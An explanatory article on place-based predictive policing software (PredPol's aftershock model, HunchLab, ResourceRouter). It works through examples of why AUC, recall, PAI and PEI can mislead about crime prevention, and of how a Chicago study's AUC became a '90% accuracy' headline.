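# Evaluating predictive policing tools: what AUC and recall show about crime prevention, and what they do not

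## How place-based crime forecasts work and what they are for

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime is likely over the next shift, day or week, so that police can send patrols there beforehand. The software divides a city into grid cells, small squares usually about 150 metres or 500 feet across, computes a risk score for each, and maps the few highest-scoring cells for officers to visit. Police in the United States and Britain have bought or tested such software since around 2010. Place forecasts give only a location and a time, but some forces have also scored people. From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police kept a list that scored residents from 0 to 500 on their chance of being a "party to violence", according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

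Crime clusters, and researchers have tried since the 1930s to find the places where it recurs (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*). Police call a small area with much more recorded crime than its surroundings a hotspot. Newer forecasting tools are also based on the idea that some hotspots are short-lived and that software can identify them while they last. After a burglary, the chance of another one nearby rises for a while, a pattern criminologists call the near repeat. Part of the reason seems to be that offenders "forage" near places they already know. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the theory behind many place forecasts, along with the fact that some places are riskier than others all year round.

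### The aftershock model

PredPol was for years the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and the company later renamed itself Geolitica. Its model, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS), comes from seismology, where one earthquake temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues describe the version that Los Angeles used. Two of them co-founded PredPol.

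In that version each cell is a box of 150 by 150 metres, roughly a city block in one of the Los Angeles police divisions. Box *n* has, at time *t*, an expected rate of crime:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i^n < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i^n)}$$

- $\lambda_n(t)$ is the score. With time in days, it is the number of crimes per day to expect in the box at that moment.
- $\mu_n$ is the background rate, which is constant in time but differs from box to box. A box with many crimes over the past 365 days gets a high one. It stands in for whatever makes the place risky (a car park, say) without anyone having to measure it.
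- The sum runs over every earlier crime in the same box, at the times $t_i^n$. Each one adds a boost, which starts at $\theta\omega$ and then decays exponentially.
- $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. As long as it is below 1, a run of crimes dies out by itself.
- $\omega$ is the speed of the decay. At 0.1 per day, a boost is down to about 37% of its first size after ten days.

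The software estimates these values from the records by expectation-maximisation, starting from a guess. For each past crime, it computes the probability that the crime belonged to the background, which is $\mu_n$ divided by $\lambda_n$ at the time of the crime, and the probability that each earlier crime in the box set it off. It then uses those probabilities to update the parameters. $\theta$ becomes the share of all crimes that look like aftershocks, $\omega$ the inverse of the average gap between a crime and its aftershock, and $\mu$ the number of background crimes per day. The software repeats these two steps until the values stop changing much.

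An example with two boxes shows how the ranking behaves. It uses invented values of $\theta$ = 0.2 and $\omega$ = 0.1 per day, so a new crime initially adds 0.02 to the rate. Box A has a steady crime problem but no recent crime. Box B is normally quiet but has just had two burglaries.

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate per day | 0.030 (about 11 crimes a year) | 0.010 (about 4 a year) |
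| Latest crimes | one, 40 days ago | two, 1 and 3 days ago |
| Boost today | 0.02 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0004 | 0.02 × (e⁻⁰·¹ + e⁻⁰·³) = 0.0329 |
| Score today | 0.0304 | 0.0429 |
| Score in five days, with no new crime | 0.0302 | 0.0300 |

The forecast ranks place B above place A today. If no more crimes occur, A will rank above B five days later. A map of last year's crime counts would have ranked A first throughout. Buyers of the software pay for the difference between these two rankings.

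The scores are also small. At 0.043 crimes a day, box B has about a 2% chance of a crime in a 12-hour shift, so an officer who stayed there all shift would nearly always have no crime to prevent. Real scores are low too, because crime is rare on any one block during any one shift.

In Los Angeles the process ran without an analyst. Every hour the police records system sent the date, time, type and address of new crime reports to a server. At four each morning the software re-estimated the parameters from the previous 365 days and ranked the boxes. The top 20 went on a map, which patrol commanders printed and handed out at roll call. Twenty boxes cover 0.45 square kilometres, or 1.3% of the Southwest division, the smallest of the three that took part. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that using a year of data was a subjective choice, though in line with earlier hotspot work.

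In this version of the formula, a crime's boost stays inside its own box, so a burglary across the street adds nothing if the street is the border between boxes. The formula also has no term for police activity. As Mohler and colleagues acknowledge, the model does not account for the possibility that a patrol cuts a run of crimes short. In the data, a box that went quiet because officers were there looks the same as one that would have gone quiet anyway.

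HunchLab, the other main system, came from Azavea, a software company in Philadelphia, and uses far more data and no simple formula. For each 500-foot cell, it can draw on crime counts over several periods from 28 to 364 days, near repeats over the last two weeks, the distance to schools and hospitals, the density of bus stops, household income, the day of the week and the police shift. From these it builds a decision tree, a series of branching questions that ends in a prediction of whether a crime will occur in the cell. It then adds several hundred more trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. Finally, it converts the result into an expected number of crimes, and the cells with the highest numbers appear as "mission grids" on the officers' map. It is harder to tell why HunchLab chose a given cell. It fitted a different model for each type of crime, and by the time Ratcliffe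 and colleagues wrote up their work, the logs that would have identified the relevant variables were no longer available because Azavea had sold the product.

### Who uses these tools now

Neither HunchLab nor PredPol still operates under its original name. ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detectors, bought HunchLab in 2018 and rebranded it. In 2023 ShotSpotter, by then called SoundThinking, hired the engineers of Geolitica, as PredPol had been renamed, and negotiated for other parts of the company, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023), which quotes reporting by WIRED. According to the digital-rights group EFF, around 38 cities used PredPol in 2021. Los Angeles had stopped using it in 2020, the same year that Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, banned predictive policing.

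SoundThinking planned to move Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product, and it now sells one called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* describes daily forecasts of patrol locations for a whole jurisdiction, with a separate risk model for each type of crime and extra data on weather, events and places that sell alcohol. The company markets the product on a page called *Predictive Policing Alternatives*, but the Atlas of Surveillance, EFF's database of police technology, lists it under "predictive policing" in its entry for Rocky Mount, North Carolina. The Atlas's label seems fairer, since the software forecasts crime by place and directs patrols accordingly.

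It is harder to tell how many police forces rely on the forecasts. SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024 but did not say how many customers it had. The company credited the increase to new features that put building gate codes and warrant information on officers' phones, so the growth is poor evidence of demand for the forecasts themselves.

In August 2025, the UK government's press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a real-time crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that could "detect, track and predict" where knife crime was likely. Ministers wanted it to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders, which would blur the line between scoring places and scoring people. An initial £4 million was to produce prototypes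 by April 2026. That month, the research funder UKRI launched a £50 million programme whose second phase of mapping work is a street-level "AI-powered national crime map", according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets* (2026). UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* page, updated in July 2026, keeps the 2030 date and sets local pilots a target of reducing the high-volume crime they address by 30%. These later descriptions refer to identifying concentrations of crime and no longer use the word "predict". It is not yet clear whether the finished map will forecast anything.

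British police forces have a map of past knife crime. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* reports that the Home Office, the interior ministry, shared the map with them in April 2026 and offered over £26 million for patrols, cameras and knife-detecting arches in 27 force areas. The map divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each. *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the Home Office's plan to halve knife crime, reports that all knife crime recorded in 2024–25 fell in under 2.5% of them.

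Much of that apparent concentration simply reflects how rare knife offences are. Police recorded between 50,000 and 55,000 a year in this period, and if each had happened in a different hexagon, they would still have filled only about 3.5% of the map. Hexagons with many offences are better evidence of hotspots, such as the two in Lambeth, south London, where police and the council found that phone robberies were the main cause.

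### Recorded crime

Crime maps and forecasts both use recorded crime, meaning crime that someone reported to the police or that officers found themselves. Recorded crime differs from the crime that actually occurs in two ways that matter here.

Victims do not report every crime. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, the crimes they forecast in Los Angeles, are all underreported. The chance that police learn of a crime also varies significantly with race, sex and age, as Jorgensen and colleagues point out, so two streets with the same number of burglaries can end up with different scores.

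Second, officers find more of some crimes where they look harder. The Home Office leaves knife possession out of its main count of knife crime because the figures change with police activity, particularly stop and search. Police recorded 28,596 possession offences in the year to September 2025, and with more searches they would probably have recorded more. If police send officers to a cell because of a forecast and add the offences they find to the data, the cell's score can rise even if crime there has not changed.

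To address these problems, SoundThinking models only serious crimes that the public typically calls in, and excludes misdemeanours and nuisance offences. This should help with the second problem but not the first, since an assault that nobody reports is missing from the data whichever crimes the company picks. Testing doesn't reveal the gap either, because developers compare a forecast with the same kind of records they used to build it.

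### From a forecast to less crime

Police buy crime forecasts to act on them. The definition of predictive policing that Ratcliffe and colleagues prefer includes the expectation that officers at the forecast place and time will deter or detect crime. They ask whether police can predict crime in very small areas and, if so, whether they can use the predictions to prevent it. The second question has several parts, so it helps to lay out the whole process as a chain of four links.

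1. **The forecast is right.** More crime is on its way to the flagged cells than to other places.
2. **Officers go there.** Patrols also have emergency calls to answer, and a list from roll call has to fit into whatever time is left. Researchers call the police time actually spent in a cell the dosage.
3. **Their presence deters.** Mohler and colleagues describe the typical case: an offender sees an officer on the block and lies low, perhaps for some hours after the officer has left. Some offences will not respond to a passing car, and an unmarked car works differently, by catching people in the act.
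4. **The crime does not simply move.** An offender may go to the next street or wait for the next shift, which criminologists call displacement. The opposite can happen too. Crime sometimes falls in nearby places or later hours as well, and the name for that is diffusion of benefits.

A forecast helps prevent crime only if it identifies the right places, police patrol them, the patrols reduce crime there, and the crime does not simply move to nearby streets. Developers mostly publish scores such as AUC and recall, which measure how well a forecast ranks places on crime records held back while building it. These scores test only the first condition, and only for recorded crime. Logs of where patrol cars went provide evidence on the second. Trials in which police send extra patrols to ordinary hotspots test the third, and also the fourth if researchers count crime in the surrounding streets,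 but these trials need no forecasting software. A trial that randomly assigns the software to some districts and not others tests all four conditions together. If crime does not fall, the result alone will not show which condition failed. If it does fall, a simple hotspot map might have worked as well, unless the comparison districts were using one.

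## What AUC, recall and area-based scores measure

The common scores all compare a forecast's ranking of the cells with the held-back crime records. They differ in how much of the ranking they use, which matters to a police force that can patrol only a few cells.

An invented city with 10,000 grid cells is enough to compare these measures. During the next shift, 50 cells will have one recorded crime each, so the base rate, the share of cells with a crime, is 0.5%. The police have enough cars to cover 20 cells.

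### Four outcomes of a yes/no forecast

Suppose that a forecast, Model A, flags 20 cells and that crimes then occur in 10 of them. Each of the 10,000 cells falls into one of four groups:

| | Crime recorded | No crime recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (FN) | 9,940 true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios come from this table:

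$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{10}{50} = 20\%$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{10}{20} = 50\%$$

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{10}{9{,}950} \approx 0.1\%$$

Recall is the share of crimes that fall in flagged cells. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020) note in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* that the "hit rate" in criminology is the same as recall, or sensitivity. A police chief can use recall to see how much of the city's crime the patrols could have been near.

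Precision is the share of flagged cells where a crime then occurs. Officers notice it most because they patrol the flagged cells where no crime happens. Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, suggest tracking precision because false alarms can make officers lose faith in the forecasts.

Accuracy, the share of all cells forecast correctly, is nearly useless here. Model A gets 9,950 of the 10,000 cells right, or 99.5%, and a forecast that never flags anything gets the same number right. *Examining Deep Learning Architectures for Crime Classification and Prediction* (2018) rejects accuracy for the same reason.

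Recall has a weakness too, because it rises with the area flagged. A force that flagged the whole city would have a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means little without the number of cells flagged. Recall also depends on what the researchers counted. Some count crimes, so three burglaries in one flagged cell are three hits, while others count cells with crime, so the same burglaries are one hit.

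### The ROC curve and AUC

Most forecasting software gives each cell a score and lets the user choose the threshold for flagging cells. Lowering the threshold flags more cells, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging the whole city. AUC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5, on average, for a random one.

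AUC also has a simpler meaning. Pick one cell with a crime and one without, both at random. AUC is the chance that the cell with the crime has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{crime}} > s_{\text{empty}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{crime}} = s_{\text{empty}})$$

A third form of AUC is the easiest to work out by hand. Each crime cell has some share of empty cells ranked above it, and AUC is 1 minus the average of these shares. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this for any model in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*.

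Model A ranks 10 of the 50 crime cells above every empty cell. It ranks each of the other 40 above 85% of the empty cells and below the other 15%. On average, the share of empty cells ranked above a crime cell is (10 × 0 + 40 × 0.15) / 50 = 0.12, so the AUC is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

Model B ranks all 50 crime cells together, just below the top 12% of the 9,950 empty cells. The average is again 0.12 and the AUC again 0.88. But patrols working down Model B's list would visit 1,194 empty cells before reaching a crime.

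Model C ranks 20 of the 50 crime cells at the top of the list and scatters the other 30 at random through the rest. No forecast could be better for a force with enough cars to patrol 20 cells, but the model's AUC is only (20 × 1 + 30 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.70.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Crimes in the top 20 cells | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Recall at 20 cells | 20% | 0% | 40% |
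| Precision at 20 cells | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Crimes in the top 1,250 cells | 10 | 50 | about 24 |

AUC does not depend on patrol capacity. With 20 flagged cells, the false positive rate can't exceed 20 / 9,950, or 0.2%. The force therefore uses only the leftmost 0.2% of the ROC curve, and the area under that strip can add at most 0.002 to the AUC. The rest of the curve describes levels of patrol that the force can't provide.

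The last row of the table shows when AUC is useful. If the city could reach 1,250 cells, say by sending burglary-prevention leaflets, Model B would be by far the best of the three. A developer who doesn't know whether the buyer will have 20 cars or 1,250 leaflets has reason to prefer AUC because it favours no particular cut-off, and McDermott and colleagues recommend it for that case. But a police force buying software for patrols knows its capacity, at least roughly.

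Model B is an extreme example, but smaller gaps between a model's AUC and its performance at the top of the list are quite possible. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) warns that a model with an AUC of 0.9 can have a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.1 in practice.

### What rarity does to a good AUC

Suppose a forecast has a recall of 80% at a false positive rate of 20%, which would be a respectable result in many fields. In the example city, this means 40 true positives (80% of 50) and 1,990 false positives (20% of 9,950). The forecast flags 2,030 cells, about a hundred times as many as the police can cover, and 2% of those flags are correct.

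The same recall and false positive rate give very different precision when crime is more or less common:

| Cells with a crime, out of 10,000 | Cells flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 31% |
| 50 | 2,030 | 2% |
| 5 | 2,003 | 0.2% |

Some crime researchers defend AUC because it is unaffected by class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Recall depends only on the cells with crime and the false positive rate only on the cells without it, so changing the ratio between the two groups doesn't change the ROC curve. All three rows of the table could therefore come from models with the same AUC, even though the forecast's usefulness to a patrol commander falls by a factor of more than 150 from the first row to the last.

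Adding empty cells leaves the AUC unchanged only if the new cells are as hard to rank as the old ones. Suppose the city extends its map by 10,000 cells of lake and farmland, and Models A and B rank all of them last. The share of empty cells ranked above each crime cell roughly halves, so the AUC of both models rises from 0.88 to 0.94, although their top 20 cells do not change.

A common remedy is to plot precision against recall instead of the ROC curve and report the area under that plot, known as AUPRC. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, gives the usual argument, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), that a large improvement in finding the rare cases may barely change AUC. If a developer improved Model B so that five of its crime cells moved to the very top of the ranking, patrols would cover five crimes instead of none, but AUC would rise only from 0.88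 to 0.892. AUPRC separates the two models much better, at about 0.22 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the claim that AUPRC is better than AUC whenever the outcome is rare. They found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without citing a source. They show that the two scores weight mistakes differently. When an empty cell is ranked just above a cell with a crime, swapping the two improves AUC by the same amount anywhere on the list, but improves AUPRC more the nearer the pair is to the top. The right weighting depends on the use and can't be determined from rarity alone.

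For patrols, the top of the list matters most, which is an argument for AUPRC. But McDermott and colleagues found that AUPRC can favor groups with higher base rates. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking improved the score most. Optimizing for AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Optimizing for AUPRC mostly improved the ranking of the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the other group's ranking worse. On four real datasets about people, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew with the difference in base rates.

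These findings are not about crime maps, but they probably apply to them. A developer who picks models by AUPRC is likely to end up with one that sorts cells well in neighbourhoods with a lot of recorded crime and less well elsewhere. That is a drawback because recorded crime depends partly on who reports and where officers look. A force that knows it can cover 20 cells can instead ask for recall and precision at 20 cells, broken down by neighbourhood if fairness is a concern.

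### Ranking places and ranking days

The example so far covers a single shift. Real tests cover months, so there are two ways to compute an AUC, and they measure different things.

A pooled AUC puts every cell on every shift into one list. Suppose a city has 1,000 busy cells, each with a 4% chance of a crime per shift, and 9,000 quiet cells, each with a chance of about 0.11%. The city still averages about 50 crimes a shift. Suppose also that a forecast gives every busy cell a 1 and every quiet cell a 0, and never changes.

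About 80% of crimes occur in busy cells, while only about 10% of the empty cell-shifts belong to busy cells. A randomly chosen crime therefore outranks a randomly chosen empty cell-shift 72% of the time and ties with it 26% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The forecast reaches this score by identifying which cells are busy, without any information about when crime will happen.

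A busy cell is 36 times as risky as a quiet one, so a force that had been patrolling at random would gain a lot from the map. But most forces already know where their busy places are, and a patrol of 20 busy cells would still meet only 0.8 crimes per shift on average.

A within-place AUC measures how often, within a single cell, a day or shift with a crime gets a higher risk score than one without. Researchers then average the results over cells. A forecast that gives each cell the same score every day gets exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. A high within-place AUC is therefore evidence that a tool can tell when a cell is at higher risk, which a static map can't do. The widely quoted AUC of about 90% for Chicago is an average of this kind.

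Within-place AUC doesn't measure how well a model chooses between places. If a quiet cell's risk triples on a Friday night, from 0.11% to 0.33%, a model that catches the change will do well on that cell, but a busy cell with a 4% risk is still about twelve times as risky. A commander deciding where to send 20 cars tonight has to compare cells, and a model can have an excellent within-place AUC even if its scores are not comparable between cells.

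### Tolerance windows

A tolerance window counts a prediction as correct if the crime occurs near the predicted time or place. A common version allows a day on either side. Even a window this small raises the score that random predictions would get.

If a cell has a crime on 7% of days and the days are independent, the chance that a three-day window contains at least one crime day is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. A flag on a random day would then be counted as correct about 20% of the time instead of 7%.

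Recall changes even more. Suppose that someone flags 20% of days at random. Without a window, the flags catch 20% of crime days. With the window, a crime day counts as caught if there is a flag on that day, the day before or the day after, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The flags are no better than before, but with their windows they cover about 49% of all days.

The effect on AUC of counting flags within a day of a crime depends on how researchers count false positives. If they relabel every day within a day of a crime as a positive, a random ranking still gets 0.5. If they instead count a crime as caught when any of the three days has a flag, and count false positives only among days with no crime nearby, then flags placed at random on a share *q* of days have a recall of 1 − (1 − *q*)³ and a false positive rate of *q*. The area under that curve is 0.75, so chance performance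 scores 0.75 under this method, not 0.5.

Windows in space work the same way. If a crime in any of the eight neighbouring cells also counts as a hit, 20 flags cover up to 180 cells, and random flags catch up to 1.8% of crimes instead of 0.2%. In their tests, Mohler and colleagues counted only crimes strictly inside a box.

A strict rule can also count useful forecasts as misses. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) mapped one week of their burglary forecasts in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* and found near misses, including a burglary one cell away from a flagged cell. An officer in the flagged cell might well have been visible from there. A spatial window is reasonable if the effect of patrols extends to the next street, provided that researchers also count the extra cells as flagged area. A time window is harder to justify for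 patrols, because a car sent on Tuesday is not there when a burglary happens on Wednesday.

### PAI

Criminologists developed the predictive accuracy index (PAI) because recall rises with the area flagged. It divides the share of crime captured by the share of area flagged:

$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here *n* is the number of crimes in the flagged cells, *N* the number in the whole city, *a* the flagged area and *A* the area of the city. Model A flags 20 of 10,000 cells, and 10 of the 50 crimes occur in them, so its PAI is 0.2 / 0.002 = 100. Mohler and Porter point out that the PAI is the crime rate in the flagged cells divided by the average rate in the city. Flagging cells at random gives a PAI of about 1.

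The predictive accuracy index (PAI) is a sensible way to compare two methods only if they are tested in the same city, on the same crimes and with the same flagged area.

The effect of area is the easiest to show. If the force flags only Model A's top 10 cells, the PAI is 200. With the same forecast, the PAI is 100 at 20 cells and 6.5 at about 1,540 cells, where Model A first catches all 50 crimes. Real forecasts show the same pattern. *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte, 2025) lists a model of robberies in New York with a PAI of 10.25 when it flags 3% of the area and 4.51 when it flags 20%. A developer could easily make a model look better than a rival's by quoting its PAI at a smaller area.

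Joshi and colleagues give an example where PAI picks the wrong model. One model finds the three worst hotspots, which have 27% of the crime in 3% of the area, for a PAI of 9. Another finds only the worst, with 10% of the crime in 1% of the area, for a PAI of 10. They propose a penalised version, which raises the area share to a power α between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PPAI} = \frac{n/N}{(a/A)^{\alpha}}$$

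This score equals PAI at α = 1 and recall at α = 0. With α = 0.9, chosen so that the score peaks at 2% of the area, the first model scores slightly higher, 6.34 to 6.31. But the choice of α can change which model ranks first. It seems simpler to have every model flag the same amount of area, set by how much the police can patrol. PAI and recall then rank the models identically.

Scores are even harder to compare between places. Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests, recording forecasts without giving them to officers, in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England. Both tests used the same software and the same number and size of boxes.

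| | Maidstone, Kent | Southwest division, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the district | 393 km² | 34 km² |
| Share of area flagged | 0.11% | 1.32% |
| Crimes caught | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 46 of 986 (4.7%) |
| PAI | 85.2 | 3.5 |

The software did better in Maidstone, where its boxes contained about twice the share of crime, though the crimes counted there also included criminal damage. But the PAI is 24 times as high, mostly because the district is larger. The 20 boxes cover 0.45 km² in both places. If all of Maidstone's crime had fallen in a built-up part as large as the Southwest division, and the researchers had left the other 359 km² off the map, the same boxes would have contained the same 60 crimes, but the PAI would have been 7.4 instead of 85.2. Including farmland in the map raises PAI for the same reason that it raises AUC.

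The concentration of crime also limits the maximum PAI. In the example city, a perfect choice of 20 cells has a PAI of 200. If 500 cells had a crime instead of 50, a perfect choice of 20 would catch only 4% of the crimes, and the PAI could not exceed 20. A mediocre forecast in a city with concentrated crime can score higher than a perfect forecast in a city where crime is more spread out.

When crime is rare, a PAI may also depend on one or two events. In 2017 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon. In the first week, the areas forecast by Mohler and Porter's burglary model contained 1 of 20 burglaries, for a PAI of 29.5. Capturing one more of the 20 would have doubled the PAI to 59, and capturing none would have made it zero. For street crime in the same week, the forecast areas contained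 99 of 629 crimes, for a PAI of 92.8, so luck mattered much less.

PAI also depends on the choice of grid. Contestants could pick the shape and angle of their cells, and Mohler and Porter optimised both. Their burglary PAI was 18.1 with a grid that the software could rotate and 13.6 with a fixed one. The difference could be a real gain if the new cells follow the streets better, but two PAI values may also differ because their grids differ.

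PAI is undefined for a shift without crime, because *N* is then zero. Ratcliffe and colleagues found that in Philadelphia, about 40% of the district-days in the property-crime phase had no property crime during the eight hours of the test. They had little choice but to leave these out, so their average PAI describes only district-days with at least one property crime during those hours.

### PEI

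The prediction efficiency index (PEI) addresses the ceiling problem. It divides the PAI achieved by the best PAI achievable with the same flagged area. The areas cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{PEI} = \frac{n}{n^*}$$

where *n*\* is the largest number of crimes that the same number of cells could have contained. Model A's 20 cells caught 10 crimes and could have caught 20, so its PEI is 0.5. This is fairer than PAI for comparing a compact city with a sprawling one, as farmland changes neither *n* nor *n*\*.

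PAI tends to be highest when a forecaster flags very little, whereas PEI can be high when a forecaster flags a lot. If Model A flags 1,540 cells, it catches 50 of a possible 50 crimes and has a perfect PEI of 1, although no one could patrol so much of the city. The Portland contest limited the flagged area to between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles, but even within that range the two scores favored different forecasts. Flaxman and colleagues tuned their model for PEI and won seven prizes for PEI and two for PAI. Mohler and Porter tuned theirs for PAI and won nine of the 20 PAI categories in the same division. Mohler and Porter consider the conflict of little practical importance, because the two scores are equivalent when the number of hotspots is fixed.

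The harder problem is that *n*\* is known only in hindsight. Suppose that the 50 crimes fall at random among 500 equally risky cells, each with a 10% chance. The best possible forecast would identify these 500 cells, but any 20 of them would contain two crimes on average, for a PEI of about 0.1. More data or computing power would not raise that average. The same forecast would have an AUC of 0.98. So a low PEI alone doesn't show whether the model is poor or the crime is largely unpredictable.

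In Portland, the best entries had a PEI of nearly 0.9 for one-week forecasts of all calls to the police combined, and up to 0.97 over longer periods. Rare crimes were much harder to forecast. When Flaxman and colleagues tried different settings of their model on past data, 41% of the settings for one week of car theft and 44% for one week of burglary had a PEI of zero. PEI equals recall when a forecaster flags more cells than there are crimes, because the best possible choice of cells would have caught every crime. Mohler and Porter's burglary forecast covered over 100 cells and there were only 20 burglaries, so its PEI of 1/20 is also its recall.

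### Scores at the level of patrol

The most useful thing a developer can publish is probably a curve of recall against the number of cells flagged. *Public decision support for low population density areas* (2019) calls this a surveillance plot. A commander picks the area that patrols can watch and reads off the share of crimes that fall in it. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) proposes a similar curve for PAI. With either curve, a buyer can look up the score for the area their own patrols can cover.

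Published studies mostly give a few points instead, and the points differ from study to study. Of the twelve that Palma-Borda and colleagues list, three report no score. The others use a mixture of AUC, accuracy, precision, hit rate, PAI and PEI. Where they state a flagged area, it is 3%, 5%, 7.2% or 20%. *Examining Deep Learning Architectures* caps the area at 5% to reflect limited police resources. But 5% of the Southwest division is about 75 boxes and 20% is about 300, while the Los Angeles police mapped 20 boxes.

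Joshi and colleagues go further and suggest assigning a value to each of the four outcomes. In their illustration, a correct prediction of either kind is worth +1, a false positive −0.5 and a false negative −1. This makes the trade-offs explicit, though they acknowledge that policing has no agreed values. Their illustrative values also show how easily the rarity of crime distorts a score. In the example city, Model A would score 9,905 points, flagging nothing would score 9,900, and Model B would score 9,870. Nearly all of these points come from the thousands of unflagged cells without crime.

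If those cells score zero, the totals are −35 for Model A, −50 for flagging nothing and −60 for Model B, which is a much clearer ranking. But the +1 for a true positive is only a guess at the value of a patrol where a crime is due, which depends on whether the patrol would have prevented the crime.

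## The 2022 Chicago study and its 90 percent figure

The best-known evidence that software can forecast crime street by street is a University of Chicago study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2022. Newspapers reported that its algorithm predicted crime a week ahead with 90% accuracy. The researchers tested the model retrospectively, training it on old crime records and scoring it on later ones.

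The work exists in three versions by nearly the same authors, and some details appear in only one of them. *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and also tried it on terrorist attacks. *Precise Event-level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals Signature of Enforcement Bias* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to six more American cities. The published 2022 paper added Portland and several more scores.

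### The data and the model

Chicago publishes a log of recorded crimes with the date, place and type of each. The team used two groups of crimes from it, violent crime (homicide, assault and battery) and property crime (burglary, theft and car theft). They divided the city into grid cells of 951 by 1,006 feet, roughly two blocks by two, and recorded only whether any crime from each group had occurred in each cell on each day.

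The researchers then dropped every cell where a crime had occurred on fewer than 5% of days, to save computing time. The remaining 2,205 cells cover about 76 of Chicago's roughly 230 square miles, so the results describe the third of the city where crime was most frequent. In these cells, a property crime occurred on 7.0% of cell-days and a violent crime on 7.7%.

The team named the model a Granger network after the economist Clive Granger, who proposed that one series of events influences another, in a statistical sense, if the past of the first improves forecasts of the second.

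1. For each pair of cells, each type of event and each delay of up to 60 days, it builds a small automaton that reads the history of one cell and moves between a few states as it reads. Each state has its own probability of a crime in the other cell. In one example the automaton has four states, three of which give a probability between 11% and 16% while the fourth gives 42%. There are about 2.6 billion possible automata. The software keeps those that reduce the uncertainty about the other cell by at least 1%, which leaves about 62 million.
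2. For each cell, it combines the surviving automata into one risk score, using gradient boosting, the same family of techniques that HunchLab used.

The network can link cells that are miles apart, whereas in the Los Angeles aftershock model a crime raises the predicted risk only in its own box. The network uses only past crimes and arrests. The team considers this a strength because nobody has to choose inputs, such as graffiti or household income, that could introduce racial bias.

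The team trained the model on data from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on 2017, but it is not quite clear how much of 2017 the test covered. The paper's text describes a test year, but its table of cities gives an end date of 11 April. The documentation for *cynet*, the team's software from ZeD@UChicago, lists a default of 100 time steps for scoring, which fits the shorter period. If the test did stop in April, it missed the summer, when Chicago has more crime, and a typical cell had only about seven days with a property crime. That is very few for measuring one cell's AUC, though the average over 2,205 cells is much steadier. The team also repeated the test for each year from 2014 to 2017, and the mean AUC changed only in the third decimal place, so the 2017 result was not unusually good.

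### How an AUC became "90% accuracy"

The mean AUC in Chicago was 0.897, which Li and colleagues explain is the score for predicting crime of any type. It was 0.87 for property crime and violent crime separately. These are within-place AUCs, averaged over cells, and they use a lenient definition of a hit.

The University of Chicago's press office turned this into a different claim, writing in *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance, but reveals bias* that the model predicts future crimes "with about 90% accuracy". Jany (2022) gave the same figure in the Los Angeles Times article *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, and so did Cities Today, a news site for city governments. Most readers would probably take it to mean that nine out of ten predicted crimes happen. The real share is much lower, as calculated below.

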